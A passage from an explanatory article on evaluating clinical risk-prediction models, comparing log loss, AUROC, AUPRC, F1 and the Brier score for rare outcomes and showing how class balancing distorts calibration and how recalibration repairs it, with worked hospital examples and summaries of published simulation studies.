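If a patient has the event, the model gave that outcome its predicted probability, p. If not, it gave the outcome 1 − p. Multiplying these probabilities over all patients gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of outcomes according to the model. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

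log-likelihood = sum of ln(p) over patients with the event + sum of ln(1 − p) over patients without it

The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so the best possible log-likelihood is 0. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average log-likelihood per patient with its sign reversed, so each patient adds a penalty and lower is better.

| Predicted probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
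|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Lowering a prediction from 1% to 0.1% reduces the log loss (the negative log-likelihood) by 0.009 if the patient does not have the event and increases it by 2.30 if the patient does. The change therefore lowers the average log loss only if fewer than about one in 255 such patients have the event. A prediction of exactly 0 for a patient who has the event gives an infinite log loss.

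Developers fit logistic regression and many neural networks by maximising the log-likelihood of the training data, but they often don't report it when they evaluate the models. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Of the papers on binary classifiers, fewer than 15% used log loss or a similar score for evaluation.

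### Dividing every probability by 100

Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC and AUPRC unchanged. No woman would then have a predicted risk above 1%, so none would be recommended for advanced surgery at the usual 10% threshold, even if she almost certainly had cancer.

The table does the same to the models for the hospital with 10,000 patients. Total loss is the negative log-likelihood summed over all patients.

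| | AUROC | Average precision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.326 | 391.5 |
| Model A, divided by 100 | 0.70 | 0.326 | 776.8 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.042 | 443.9 |
| Model B, divided by 100 | 0.85 | 0.042 | 807.4 |
| 1% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.010 | 560.0 |

After the division, model A predicts a risk of 0.8% for a group in which 80% of patients have the event. The loss for each of the 100 events rises by ln(100), or 4.61, which adds 460.5 to the total. The lower predictions for patients without the event reduce the total by only 75.2. Model A's total loss is now worse than that of a model that predicts the prevalence for everyone, although model A still ranks patients exactly as well as before.

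### Why the true risk gives the lowest expected loss

Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p. The expected penalty is

L(p) = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is

(p − q) / (p × (1 − p))

The denominator is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The expected penalty therefore falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards, and no other prediction does as well as the true risk. Subtracting the penalty at q from the penalty at p gives the cost of being wrong:

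L(p) − L(q) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when p = q and positive otherwise. The table shows its size for a patient with a true risk of 10%.

| Prediction | Expected penalty | Excess over the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.692 | 0.367 |
| 1% | 0.470 | 0.144 |
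| 5% | 0.346 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.368 |

Even the true risk has an expected penalty of 0.325, because nobody knows whether this patient will be the one in ten.

Mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), lacks this property. For a patient with true risk q and predicted risk p, its expected value is q + p × (1 − 2q), which is lowest at p = 0 whenever the true risk is below 50%. Minimising it for a rare event therefore favours predicting that the event never happens. In the hospital, predicting a risk of 0 for everyone gives a mean absolute error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0135 for model A.

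### Strictly proper, semi-proper and improper metrics

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. They trace the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Their definition applies to scores calculated for each forecast, but Van Calster and colleagues extend it to metrics such as AUROC that can only be calculated on a set of patients. They call metrics that are proper but not strictly proper "semi-proper".

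| Class | How the true probabilities score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper | Better than any others | Log-likelihood, log loss, Brier score |
| Semi-proper | At least as well as any others, but some wrong ones tie with them | AUROC, AUPRC, net benefit |
| Improper | Sometimes worse than wrong ones | F1 score, mean absolute error, accuracy at most thresholds |

AUROC and AUPRC are semi-proper, which means that predicting every patient's true risk maximises both, but so does predicting wrong probabilities that rank patients in the same order.

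Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the classes with a simulation in which they knew every patient's true risk. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with a prevalence of 30% and a decision threshold of 10%. They then compared the true model with ten distorted versions, three of which are shown in the table. The "exaggerated" version divides risks below the prevalence by ten and moves the others nine tenths of the way to 100%, so 20% becomes 2% and 40% becomes 94%.

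| Model | Log loss | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.530 | 0.746 | 0.566 | 0.500 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.605 | 0.746 | 0.566 | 0.562 |
| Exaggerated | 0.854 | 0.746 | 0.566 | 0.563 |
| One predictor given four times its true weight | 0.554 | 0.733 | 0.548 | 0.517 |

Only log loss ranks the true model above all three wrong ones. AUROC and AUPRC are lower for the model with the wrong weight, which changes the order of patients, but not for the other two. F1 is higher for all three wrong models than for the true one. The exaggerated model predicts risks below the 10% threshold for patients whose true risks are between 10% and 30%, which removes many false positives and so raises F1. But a 10% threshold means those patients should be treated, and net benefit falls from 0.231 to 0.183.

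F1 is not always semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence, although Van Calster and colleagues describe it that way and it was so in their simulation. Suppose 10,000 patients include 50 with a risk of 80%, 2,000 with a risk of 2% and 7,950 with a risk of about 0.25%, which makes the prevalence 1%. At a threshold of 1%, a model with the true probabilities would flag 2,050 patients, 80 of whom have the event, for an F1 of 0.07. A model that wrongly gave the middle group a risk of 0.5% would flag only the 50 patients at highest risk and have a higher F1 of 0.53.

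Strict properness guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score, but neither model A nor model B has the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently, however much data there is. A lower log loss for model A is therefore evidence that A is better under one particular way of adding up errors, and it helps to know where the difference comes from.

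### Splitting the loss into its parts

*Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg with showing, in 1983, that any proper score splits into a part due to miscalibration and a part that would remain after perfect recalibration. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split the second part again:

loss = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

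Calculating the parts takes three sets of predictions for the same patients:

- the model's own probabilities
- recalibrated probabilities, which replace each prediction with the observed share of events among patients with that prediction, pooling neighbouring predictions where necessary so that the shares never fall as predicted risk rises
- the prevalence, given to everyone

Uncertainty is the loss from predicting the prevalence for every patient, so it's the same for every model. Miscalibration is the loss that recalibration removes. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated model's loss is than the uncertainty. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, and that, with a strictly proper score, miscalibration is 0 only if the model is calibrated on the data.

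| | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 560.0 | 0 | 168.5 | 391.5 |
| Model B | 560.0 | 0 | 116.1 | 443.9 |
| Model A, divided by 100 | 560.0 | 385.3 | 168.5 | 776.8 |

Models A and B are both calibrated, so the difference of 52.4 in log-likelihood comes entirely from how they separate patients. This separation is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each group's risk and the prevalence, multiplied by the number of patients in the group and summed over the groups. It differs from the discrimination that AUROC measures, since AUROC is higher for model B.

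| | Patients | Risk | Reduction in loss per patient | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, high-risk group | 50 | 80% | 3.19 | 159.3 |
| Model A, low-risk group | 9,950 | 0.603% | 0.0009 | 9.2 |
| Model B, high-risk group | 2,000 | 4.5% | 0.033 | 66.6 |
| Model B, low-risk group | 8,000 | 0.125% | 0.006 | 49.5 |

Nearly all of model A's reduction in log loss, compared with predicting the prevalence for everyone, comes from 50 patients. Raising a prediction from 1% to 80% for a patient who has the outcome reduces log loss far more than raising it to 4.5%. Log loss therefore ranks the two models in the same order as AUPRC, but not for quite the same reason. Over 40% of model B's reduction comes from the 8,000 patients it correctly places at very low risk, who contribute almost nothing to its average precision.

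For a calibrated model, the distribution of predicted risks determines both the log-likelihood and AUROC. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, calculated both metrics for several smooth distributions and found that they improve as the risks spread further from their mean. The metrics would usually agree when comparing models whose risk distributions have such similar shapes. Model A's risks have a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for model B, but model A's spread comes from a small group at one extreme, which barely raises its AUROC.

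### The information a model leaves out

A calibrated model can still be wrong about individuals. Some patients in model B's 4.5% group presumably have a risk of 20% and others 1%, but the model can't distinguish between them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) therefore divides the loss that remains after recalibration into two parts: loss from information the model discards, and loss from uncertainty that would remain even if it used every predictor perfectly.

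The hospital can estimate the discarded information if it has a better model to compare with. Suppose the groups assigned by models A and B were independent of each other among patients with the event, and also among patients without it. A model that used both sets of groups correctly would then have an expected total loss of about 312. Model A's loss of 391.5 is about 80 higher because it doesn't use model B's groups, and model B's loss would be about 132 higher because it doesn't use model A's. On these assumptions, combining the models would reduce the loss more than choosing the better one.

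### How to read the number

Van Calster and colleagues object that the values of such measures have no intuitive interpretation. Model A's log loss of 0.039 per patient does mean little by itself. Readers need to compare it with the log loss of a model that predicts the prevalence for every patient, which Stern lists for several prevalences.

| Prevalence | Log loss of the prevalence-only model |
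|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

A log loss of 0.05 would be excellent for a common outcome, but at a prevalence of 1% it's only slightly better than predicting a 1% risk for every patient. ADNEX has a log loss of 0.41, ten times that of model A, yet it improves more on its own baseline of 0.69.

A pseudo R-squared expresses this improvement as a proportion. McFadden's version is the simplest:

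McFadden's R-squared = 1 − (model's total loss / prevalence-only model's total loss)

It is 0 for a model no better than predicting the prevalence for every patient, 1 for a perfect model and negative for a model that does worse than the prevalence, such as model A with its predictions divided by 100. The Cox–Snell version is 1 − exp(−2 × reduction in loss per patient). Its maximum depends on the prevalence and is 0.106 when the prevalence is 1%, so Nagelkerke's version divides the Cox–Snell value by that maximum.

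| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Cox–Snell | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Nagelkerke | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The same model could have an R-squared of 0.03 or 0.31 depending on the version used, so an R-squared reported without its version is ambiguous. Unlike R-squared in linear regression, none of these versions measures the share of variation explained.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that rescaling a proper score against a baseline generally makes it improper, whereas Van Calster and colleagues class all three versions of pseudo R-squared as strictly proper. Rescaling can make a score improper because the baseline's loss depends on how many events occur, so the rescaled score is no longer a sum of individual patients' scores. For the Brier score, the gain from reporting a probability other than the one you believe disappears as the number of forecasts grows, and Gneiting and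 Raftery suggest that similar arguments may apply to other scores. Models compared on the same patients share the same baseline, so each pseudo R-squared ranks them exactly as the log-likelihood does.

The difference in total loss between two models is the log of the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the observed outcomes. Model A's total loss is 52.4 lower than model B's, so it assigned those outcomes e^52.4 times as much probability, a factor of more than 10²². Over 10,000 patients, that is a geometric average of about 0.5% more probability for each patient's outcome. Twice the difference is the statistic in a likelihood-ratio test, which applies when one model extends the other.

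Log loss can also be read as a measure of harm from wrong decisions. Suppose a clinician acts when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold t, and assigns a harm of t to each false positive and 1 − t to each false negative, matching the ratio of harms that the threshold implies. Flores and colleagues show that adding up the average harm per patient over all thresholds, weighted evenly on the log-odds scale, gives exactly the log loss. On that scale, the range of thresholds from 1% to 10% counts as much as the range from 50% to 92%. Log loss therefore gives substantial weight to low thresholds, where most decisions about rare events lie, but also to thresholds that no clinician would use.

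### Log loss and prevalence

Another objection is that log loss changes with prevalence, as the baseline values show. Raw values therefore cannot be compared between hospitals. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because a good score may otherwise reflect an easy prediction task instead of a good model.

A pseudo R-squared corrects for the baseline log-likelihood but still depends on prevalence. Suppose half of the hospital's patients had the event, models A and B kept their sensitivities and false positive rates, and developers recalibrated both to the new prevalence. McFadden's R-squared would fall from 0.30 to 0.23 for model A and rise from 0.21 to 0.41 for model B. The models' order would reverse at a prevalence between 7% and 8%. Their order by average precision would also reverse, but only at about 21%.

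Log loss's dependence on prevalence is no disadvantage when choosing between models for one population, because prevalence affects how informative their predictions are. When events are rare, a group with an 80% risk is at far higher risk than everyone else. When half of all patients have the event, finding 40% of them with near certainty is less informative than sorting most patients roughly into the right half. A developer who knows where the model will be used should therefore calculate log loss at that population's prevalence.

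### One number for two qualities

Van Calster and colleagues also argue that because log loss combines discrimination with calibration, it is often less informative than assessing each separately. A developer can't tell from a poor value whether to look for better predictors or correct the probabilities. They therefore consider log-likelihood acceptable but not essential for reporting on a single model, and recommend AUROC and a calibration plot instead. They add that overall measures are more convenient for comparing models, although their guidance didn't focus on comparison.

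Choosing between two models requires a way to weigh discrimination against calibration. AUROC and calibration error are on different scales, so they can't be meaningfully added. The parts of log loss share one scale, and the decomposition shows how much each contributes. ADNEX had a total loss of 370 in the 894 women, compared with 619 for the prevalence alone. A simple two-parameter recalibration lowered the loss to 337 and left AUROC at 0.911. The miscalibration it corrected had therefore added 33 to the loss, while the model's discrimination reduced the loss by at least 282 relative to the prevalence alone.

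Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer from a large American screening dataset, and the trade-off between calibration and discrimination affected the ranking. A logistic regression that included breast density had an AUROC of 0.606 and a log loss of 0.156, while an XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.574 and a log loss of 0.155. The decomposition showed that XGBoost was much better calibrated and only slightly worse at separating patients. A clinic that had to use one of the models without recalibrating it would have a slight reason to prefer XGBoost. If the clinic could first recalibrate the logistic regression on its own patients, that model would probably be the better choice because it discriminates better.

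## What happens when the ranking is right but the probabilities are wrong?

Wrong probabilities don't change AUROC or AUPRC if the ranking is right, but they lead clinicians who act at a probability threshold to treat too many or too few patients. When events are rare, a common cause of wrong probabilities is training on artificially balanced data. Developers balance the data by randomly discarding patients without the event (random undersampling), randomly duplicating patients with it (random oversampling), or using SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which creates synthetic patients with the event by interpolating between similar real ones.

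### Why balancing multiplies the odds

A model's predicted odds for a patient have two parts:

predicted odds = odds of the event in the training data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of a patient's characteristics among patients with the event, divided by their frequency among patients without it. Balancing the training data by discarding or duplicating patients at random leaves this ratio unchanged on average. But if the prevalence is 1%, balancing raises the odds of the event in the training data from 1/99 to 1, which multiplies each patient's predicted odds by 99.

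If developers had trained models A and B on balanced samples of the hospital's patients, model B would have predicted 82% instead of 4.5%, and 11% instead of 0.125%.

| | High-risk group | Low-risk group | Events predicted | AUROC | Average precision | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.603% | 100 | 0.70 | 0.326 | 0.039 |
| Model A, balanced | 99.7% | 37.5% | 3,780 | 0.70 | 0.326 | 0.48 |
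| Model B | 4.5% | 0.125% | 100 | 0.85 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Model B, balanced | 82% | 11% | 2,530 | 0.85 | 0.042 | 0.43 |

The balanced version of model B predicts about 2,530 events where 100 occur. Its log loss is nearly eight times that of a model that gives everyone a 1% risk (0.056). At a threshold of 3%, the original model B flags 2,000 patients, and the balanced version flags all 10,000.

Balancing also changes which model has the better log loss. Model A was slightly better when both were calibrated, but it is worse after balancing because it predicts a 37.5% risk for 9,950 patients.

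### Measuring the error

The simplest check is to compare the number of events predicted with the number observed. Researchers also fit two small logistic regressions to the outcomes of patients the model hasn't seen:

log-odds of the event = a + predicted log-odds

log-odds of the event = c + b × predicted log-odds

The calibration intercept, a, should be 0. A negative value means the model overestimates risk on average. The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A lower value means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

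The balanced model B has a calibration intercept of −4.6, which is −ln(99), and a slope of exactly 1. Someone who looked only at the slope would think the model was well calibrated.

A calibration plot shows the observed share of events against the predicted probability, so a calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The balanced model B has points at 82% predicted and 4.5% observed, and at 11% predicted and 0.125% observed. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, note that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee a curve close to the diagonal, because errors in different parts of the range can cancel out. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve.

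### Logistic regression

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated 24 scenarios. They varied the prevalence (1%, 10% or 30%), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000 patients). In each scenario they repeated the training 2,000 times, with and without balancing, and tested the models on 100,000 new patients.

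Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when events were rare, because it discards so much data. At a prevalence of 1%, a training set of 2,500 patients shrinks to about 25 with the event and 25 without it.

The calibration intercepts were close to what the change in odds predicts.

| Prevalence | Intercept expected from balancing | Median intercepts after balancing | Median intercepts without balancing |
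|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |

They also built models to diagnose ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. At a threshold of 50%, the standard unbalanced model had a sensitivity of only 31% and a specificity of 96%. Results like this lead developers to balance their data. Balancing brought both to around 75%, but so did lowering the unbalanced model's threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data.

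### Machine-learning models

More flexible models might respond differently. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms, two of which undersample by design, with four ways of balancing the classes and a control with no added balancing. They trained each of the 30 combinations on 2,000 datasets in each of 18 simulated scenarios, with prevalences of 50%, 20% and 2%.

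When the data were imbalanced, models trained without any balancing were on average at least as well calibrated as the others, and the balanced models nearly always overestimated risk. The effect of balancing on discrimination depended on the algorithm. The table shows medians for one scenario with a prevalence of 2%.

| | AUROC, no balancing | AUROC, undersampling | AUROC, SMOTE | Slope, no balancing | Slope, SMOTE |
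|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.22 |

Carriero and colleagues describe the gains in discrimination as slight, but the support vector machine's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.84 after undersampling. This is the best evidence for balancing in any of the three studies. However, the increase only brought the support vector machine's AUROC up to that of an ordinary logistic regression fitted to the original data.

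Models trained without rebalancing the data weren't always well calibrated either. At a prevalence of 2%, their calibration curves varied widely from one simulated dataset to the next, although their errors averaged about zero.

The team then predicted death within 90 days of admission to intensive care, training on 976 patients and testing on 33,122, of whom 17% died. Every balanced model overestimated risk, including the random forest with oversampling, which had often been well calibrated in the simulations. Balancing lowered AUROC for every algorithm except the support vector machine, and the random forest without balancing had the highest AUROC.

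### Ten clinical datasets

Simulations don't show whether the same thing happens to existing clinical models. For *Tipping the Balance*, researchers retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total and prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the original developers of several models to do the retraining, changing only the class balance.

The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. After undersampling, four of the models ranked patients about as well as before but gave less accurate probabilities.

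| Outcome and model | Prevalence | AUROC, before and after | Intercept, before and after | Intercept expected from balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes (XGBoost) | 4.0% | 0.83, 0.83 | −0.20, −3.42 | −3.18 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care (gradient boosting) | 4.6% | 0.89, 0.88 | −0.05, −3.16 | −3.03 |
| Coronary artery disease (logistic regression) | 11.1% | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.05, −2.12 | −2.08 |
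| Self-reported diabetes (neural network) | 13.9% | 0.83, 0.82 | −0.09, −1.83 | −1.82 |

The multiplication of the odds therefore explains most of the miscalibration in these real models, whatever the algorithm. It also explains the result in the sepsis dataset, which looks like an exception because balancing gave a positive intercept of about 2.5. The researchers had coded survival, the common outcome (92.6%), as the event, so balancing made the predicted probability of survival too low and the implied risk of death too high.

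Undersampling clearly raised AUROC in only one case, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The forest trained without undersampling was a weak comparator because its predictions were far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.11.

Developers who evaluate a balanced model only by its ranking or its F1 score won't see that its probabilities are wrong. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

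### Repairing the probabilities

If developers know how they changed the class ratio, they can reverse the multiplication:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds in the target population / odds in the training data)

For model B, a probability of 82% corresponds to odds of 4.66. Dividing by 99 gives odds of 0.047, or a probability of 4.5%. The correction needs the prevalence in the target population but no outcomes for individual patients. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a correction of this kind for models trained on balanced data, which were very poorly calibrated in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial.

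Developers can also estimate the shift by fitting the intercept a to the original, unbalanced data and adding it to every predicted log-odds. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this, the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for a standard logistic regression with 24 predictors and about 25 events, which undersampling had left with too little data to fit.

The formula is less reliable after SMOTE, which changes the mix of characteristics among patients with the event as well as their number. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the formula on five public datasets, most from outside medicine. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.090 after SMOTE, 0.096 when the formula was then applied, and 0.026 when isotonic regression was used instead. Isotonic regression learns the correction from data held out of training and requires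 only that corrected risks never fall as predicted risks rise.

Logistic recalibration is a simpler way to learn from new patients. It fits c and b in the second regression above and replaces each prediction with the risk from the fitted regression. Changing c moves all the risks up or down, and changing b corrects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so AUROC and AUPRC don't change.

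Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration couldn't always correct the miscalibration caused by balancing the classes, but they adjusted only the intercept, which can't change the calibration slope. XGBoost with SMOTE had a slope of 0.22 before this adjustment and would have had the same slope after it. Their result is a good reason to recalibrate both the intercept and the slope, but it doesn't show that doing so would fail to fix such a model.

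### ADNEX before and after recalibration

Recalibration can make a model look worse on some popular metrics. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on the 894 women in their example. Before recalibration, 23% more women had malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted, whereas a balanced model overestimates risk.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0 |
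| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| AUPRC | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Total log loss | 370 | 337 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity at 10% threshold | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity at 10% threshold | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Precision at 10% threshold | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy at 10% threshold | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at 10% threshold | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The intercept and slope are perfect after the correction because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same women. The strictly proper measures, log loss and the Brier score, improved, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points and F1 also fell.

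Recalibration raised most of the predicted risks, so more women passed the 10% threshold. ADNEX flagged 13 more women with malignant tumours and 105 more with benign ones, or about eight false positives for each extra cancer. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false positives per extra cancer, so net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy fell because it weights both kinds of error equally, and recalibration added 105 errors while correcting 13. A developer who selected by accuracy or F1 would have kept the version that underestimated the risk of cancer.

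### Does it matter if someone can repair the probabilities later?

A defender of ranking metrics could argue that miscalibration is a minor fault, because recalibration is easy and good discrimination is hard to achieve. AUROC implicitly reflects this view. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that AUROC measures how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform.

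Wrong probabilities don't matter when users need only the ranking. If a hospital can investigate only 50 patients, the model selects the same 50 whether it gives them a risk of 80% or 99.7%. When users do need the probabilities, the hospital can correct them if the error preserves the order of the patients and there are enough outcomes to estimate the correction.

At a prevalence of 1%, collecting the 200 events suggested for a calibration curve takes about 20,000 patients, twice as many as the hospital has. Correcting only the intercept requires fewer patients. With the hospital's 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for model B's corrected odds would run from about 18% below the estimate to 22% above it. For a clinic with 1,000 patients and 10 events, the interval would run from about half the estimate to almost twice it.

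Recalibrating all patients together doesn't fix the probabilities when the error differs between groups. Flores and colleagues examined a widely used score for predicting death in intensive care. Its AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. African American patients made up only about 10% of the dataset, so a single correction fitted to everyone would have changed little for them. Their small number also means that this result may not hold in the full database. Correcting each group separately would change the order of patients across groups, so in a case like this the overall ranking was also wrong.

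Recalibration also can't recover information that the model never learned. If undersampling leaves 25 patients with the event and 25 without it, the model may rank patients poorly, and adjusting its probabilities won't improve the ranking. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that balancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if balancing improves discrimination. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but the average fell to 0.848 after recalibration, partly because recalibration needed 30% of the training data.

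Someone has to recalibrate the model before clinicians use it. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two models that predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk, while QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. At the usual risk threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would have selected 110. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would have meant treating nearly twice as many men, even though the AUROCs differed by only 0.005. Populations and referral patterns also change, so a hospital may have to recalibrate its model again.

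Developers should therefore compare models in the form in which clinicians will use them. If the hospital will use the balanced models A and B as they are, B has the better log loss, though both do worse than predicting a 1% risk for everyone. If the hospital will recalibrate whichever model it chooses, the developer should recalibrate both before comparing them. Model A is then ahead again.

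## Should log-likelihood or the Brier score be used for rare outcomes?

Log-likelihood is usually the better choice for rare outcomes, because the Brier score barely responds to differences between small risks. Both are strictly proper, so predicting the true risk gives the best expected score on either. The main drawback of log-likelihood is that one confident mistake can dominate it.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p, the expected score is

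q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so an error in the predicted probability raises the expected score by the square of that error, which is 0 only when p = q. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026) apply the same identity to a whole population in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*. Two models tested on the same patients share the term q × (1 − q), so the difference between their expected Brier scores equals the difference between their mean squared errors, even though nobody knows any patient's true risk.

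### The scaled Brier score

A model that predicts the prevalence π for everyone has a Brier score of π × (1 − π), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. At a prevalence of 1%, a Brier score of 0.01 is therefore slightly worse than the score from predicting 1% for everyone, even though it looks excellent. (The value at 1% is misprinted as 0.09 in the 2024 preprint by Van Calster and colleagues.)

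The scaled Brier score corrects for this baseline, as McFadden's R-squared does for log loss:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (model's Brier score / prevalence-only model's Brier score)

The scaled Brier score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a model predicts 100% for every event and 0% for every non-event. In *The index of prediction accuracy*, Kattan and Gerds (2018) recommend the score under that name because they find its values easy to interpret.

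| | Brier score | Scaled Brier score | McFadden's R-squared (from log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0068 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.0096 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Model A does better than model B on both log-likelihood and the Brier score, but model B looks almost useless on the Brier score. For a calibrated model, the scaled Brier score equals the average predicted risk in patients with the event minus the average in patients without it. These averages are 32.4% and 0.7% for model A, and 4.1% and 1.0% for model B. Model B can't have a high scaled Brier score because it never predicts a risk above 4.5%.

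### Misreadings of the Brier score

A perfect model, meaning one that gives every patient their true risk, has a positive Brier score unless all the risks are 0% or 100%. A score of 0 in real data therefore probably means overfitting or an error. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief that a perfect model scores 0 as the first of five common mistakes.

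The second is to compare Brier scores from different datasets. Hoessly simulated outcomes using risks from two logistic regressions on American survey data, one for osteoporosis (7% of people) and one for smoking (26%). Predicting the true risks gave a median Brier score of 0.054 for osteoporosis and 0.168 for smoking. When Hoessly added ten percentage points to every predicted osteoporosis risk, the score rose to 0.064, still far below the score for predicting the true smoking risks.

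Brier scores from different datasets aren't comparable even when the prevalence is the same. In two simulated populations, each with an average risk of 50%, inaccurate predictions scored 0.179 where the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. This was better (lower) than the 0.200 that perfect predictions scored where the risks were closer to 50%.

The third mistake is to take a low Brier score as evidence of good calibration. The biased osteoporosis model predicts an average risk of about 17% when 7% of people have the disease, yet it scores 0.064, about the same as the 0.065 obtained by predicting 7% for everyone. A reader couldn't tell from the score alone that the model predicts more than twice as many cases as occur.

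The last two mistakes concern the prevalence-only baseline. An informative model can score close to it. Even the true osteoporosis risks improved on the baseline by only about 0.011, because most people's risks were close to the average. A sensible model can also score worse than the baseline by chance. In simulations with 300 patients and true risks spread evenly between 0 and 20%, predicting each patient's true risk scored worse than the baseline 6% of the time.

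The published version, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, recommends reporting calibration and discrimination alongside the score.

### How the scores treat small risks

The Brier score depends on the absolute error, so a prediction that is one percentage point too high raises the expected score by 0.0001 whether the true risk is 1% or 50%. Log loss penalizes the same error much more at low risk, with an expected increase of 0.0031 at a true risk of 1% and 0.0002 at 50%.

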